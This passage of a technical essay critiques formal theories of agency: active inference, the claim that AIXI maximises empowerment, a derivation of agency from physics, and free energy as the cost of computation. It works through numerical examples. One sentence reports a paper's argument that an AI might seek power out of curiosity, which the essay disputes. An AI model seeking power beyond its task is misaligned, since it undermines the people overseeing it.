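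Active inference can also be tested here in the way suggested for the dark room, by estimating an agent's preferences from some choices and using them to predict others. Suppose an agent takes R in the original problem, so its $\beta$ is below 1.67. When L's reward is 0.8 instead, it takes L, so its $\beta$ is above 0.83. Now make the worlds equally likely and set L's reward to 0.9. R gives up $0.4\beta$ in weighted expected reward and gains 0.69 nats of information, so an active-inference agent with any $\beta$ between those bounds should take R. AIXI with one step left should take L, because L's expected reward is 0.9 and R's is 0.5.

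If the agent takes L, this active-inference model of it is wrong, but that doesn't refute the free-energy principle. In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, Hohwy (2020) mentions the option of setting the principle aside and studying testable "process theories" instead. That seems right for predicting choices.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) tries to connect the two models formally. It claims that AIXI's planning is equivalent to minimising expected variational free energy, and that Self-AIXI, the version that predicts its own actions, comes to maximise empowerment.

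Empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions on what it later senses, is formally the largest amount of information that those actions can carry about its future:

$$\max_{p}\; I(\text{actions};\,\text{future}),$$

where $p$ is a distribution over action sequences. To calculate the information exactly, one needs the probability of each action sequence given the future that followed. Variational empowerment uses an approximation, which makes it a lower bound. The gap is the KL divergence of the approximation from the exact probabilities.

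Hayashi and Takahashi treat the optimal policy as the exact probabilities and Self-AIXI's predictions about itself as the approximation. Under suitable assumptions, these predictions approach the optimal policy, so the gap between the two closes. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

But closing the gap only makes the estimate of empowerment accurate, without giving the agent any more control. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms for the rest of its life. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the agent's actions there have no effect. The second gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and offers four actions with four distinguishable outcomes. An agent that maximises empowerment enters the second room, while one that maximises reward enters the first, where its empowerment is zero even if it predicts itself perfectly.

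Their argument also relies on adding a term to Self-AIXI's objective that measures the distance between its predictions and the optimal policy. To calculate this term, the agent would already have to know the policy it is looking for. The term's coefficient also changes sign within the paper's appendix. With a positive sign, the agent would favour actions that the optimal policy takes less often than the agent predicts.

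The first step in the claimed equivalence with free energy is to turn AIXI's action values into probabilities, so that the best action is also the most probable. This conversion works for any way of scoring actions and doesn't add a preference for gaining information. In the one-step problem, AIXI still takes L, while an active-inference agent with $\beta=1$ takes R.

Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that an AI might seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward. That could be true of an agent with an empowerment goal, but their mathematics doesn't show that AIXI has one. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

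The link between empowerment and $G$ is also partial. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) cites an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. The paper also rewrites empowerment as an energy to minimise, but notes that this energy isn't a proper variational free energy because it lacks a generative model.

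### Deriving agency from physics

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao et al., 2024) argues that physics itself leads to $G$. It treats the agent and its environment as one random process with countably many possible histories. Its main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the outside world determines everything the agent observes and does. The paper justifies this by noting that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

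Let $s$ be the external history, $o$ the observations and $a$ the agent's future actions, with all probabilities conditional on the agent's past. They define

$$G(a)=\mathbf E\big[\ln P(s\mid a)-\ln P(s,o)\big]$$

and prove that $G(a)=-\ln P(a)$, so the most probable actions have the lowest $G$. They interpret $P(s\mid a)$ as the agent's predictions and $P(s,o)$ as its preferences.

The proof relies on the fact that $s$ determines both $o$ and $a$. For any history that includes the actions $a$, $P(s,o)$ equals $P(s)$, and $P(s\mid a)$ equals $P(s)/P(a)$. Subtracting $\ln P(s,o)$ from $\ln P(s\mid a)$ leaves $-\ln P(a)$.

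Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, and the commuter takes the bus if it rains and walks otherwise. Then $G$ is $\ln(1/0.25)$, or 1.39, for the bus and $\ln(1/0.75)$, or 0.29, for walking. On this interpretation she prefers dry days, but $G$ is lower for walking only because dry days are more common, and it would be lower even if she loved rain.

The theorem therefore restates how often an agent acts in a certain way, but can't show that it ought to. Da Costa and colleagues present the theory's universality as an advantage because it lets researchers describe other agents in a common form and compare their assumptions. This is a reasonable use, but a form that fits every agent meeting the theorem's assumptions can't distinguish the rational ones from the rest.

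The precision assumption also removes ambiguity, one of the two quantities that the agent supposedly minimises, because ambiguity is zero if the external history determines the observations. Practical models have ambiguity because they describe the world less completely, but they don't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

Da Costa and colleagues also claim that active inference is risk-averse. In their simulated maze, one arm pays \$1,000 per step, another costs \$1,000 per step, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. The agent has two moves. Going to the cue first guarantees \$1,000 in total, while trying an arm first yields \$0 or \$2,000 with equal probability. They say that an active-inference agent goes to the cue first, and that a reward maximiser chooses its first move at random because every location pays \$0 on average.

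A reward maximiser that plans both moves would never waste the first by staying put, though it would be indifferent between the cue and an arm. The simulation's log preferences are proportional to money, so an even gamble on gaining or losing \$1,000 has the same average log preference as a certain \$0. The formula for risk therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid the gamble. A designer could add one by making losses count for more than equal gains, but the paper concedes that this would work for a reward maximiser too.

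### Free energy as the price of computation

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use free energy to describe an agent that can't afford to find the best action. The agent starts with default choice probabilities $p_0(x)$ and pays to change them. They assume that the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive changes add up, and that less probable events cost more. The cost of making an event with probability $p$ certain must then be $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$. With $U(x)$ for the utility of option $x$, the agent maximises

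$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

and the solution is $p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$. Here $\beta$ measures how much computation the agent can afford. At zero it keeps its default behaviour, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes a perfect maximiser.

Suppose the utilities in the one-step problem are the expected rewards, 0.5 for L and 0.2 for R, and the default is an even chance of each. The agent then takes R 43% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 5% if $\beta=10$. It takes R because it hasn't fully worked out that L is better, and it never takes R more than half the time. An active-inference agent that chooses with probabilities proportional to $e^{-G}$ takes R 55% of the time if $\beta=1$, because the information R provides lowers $G$. An experiment that measured the default separately could distinguish the two agents.

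The two kinds of free energy coincide in some cases. If $\beta=1$ and the utility of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evidence, Ortega and Braun's solution is Bayes' rule. In the wet-grass example, this raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.69. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) stresses that the interpretations still differ. Ortega and Braun's free energy penalizes a change in behaviour, while the other measures how well a belief approximates a posterior.

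An agent that tried to calculate the best trade-off between reward and computation would face a harder problem than a perfect maximiser does. Ortega and Braun avoid this by assuming that the agent can't reason about its limits. It tries options at random until its resources run out, then takes the best one it found. In one of their examples, the agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, loses 0.02 for each draw, and does best if it stops after about 35 draws.

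They prove that the resulting choices approach the free-energy solution exponentially fast as the number of draws grows. But the choices and the solution both approach certainty about the best option, and the theorem may guarantee nothing when there are few draws. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) likewise says that interrupted planning will *appear* to optimise free energy. The paper contrasts this with Stuart Russell's approach, in which an agent reasons about which computations are worth doing.

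The theory has practical uses. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes planners that use random sampling to produce exactly the free-energy choices without searching every option.

However, the cost depends on how far the choice probabilities move, which can be a poor guide to the computation needed to move them. Suppose an agent must say whether a digit of $\pi$ is even, starting from an even chance of each answer. Becoming certain costs $0.69/\beta$ for both the third digit and the $10^{30}$th, though the $10^{30}$th takes far longer to calculate. Switching from a coin toss to AIXI's choice between two actions would also cost at most $0.69/\beta$, although no program can compute AIXI's choices in general. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their costs and a program's time and memory to later work.

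Lewandowski and colleagues raise the related concern that explicit limits on an agent can be ad hoc. Their embedded agents need no penalty for computation because the environment already limits them, but the model doesn't specify how much computation an agent should devote to a decision.
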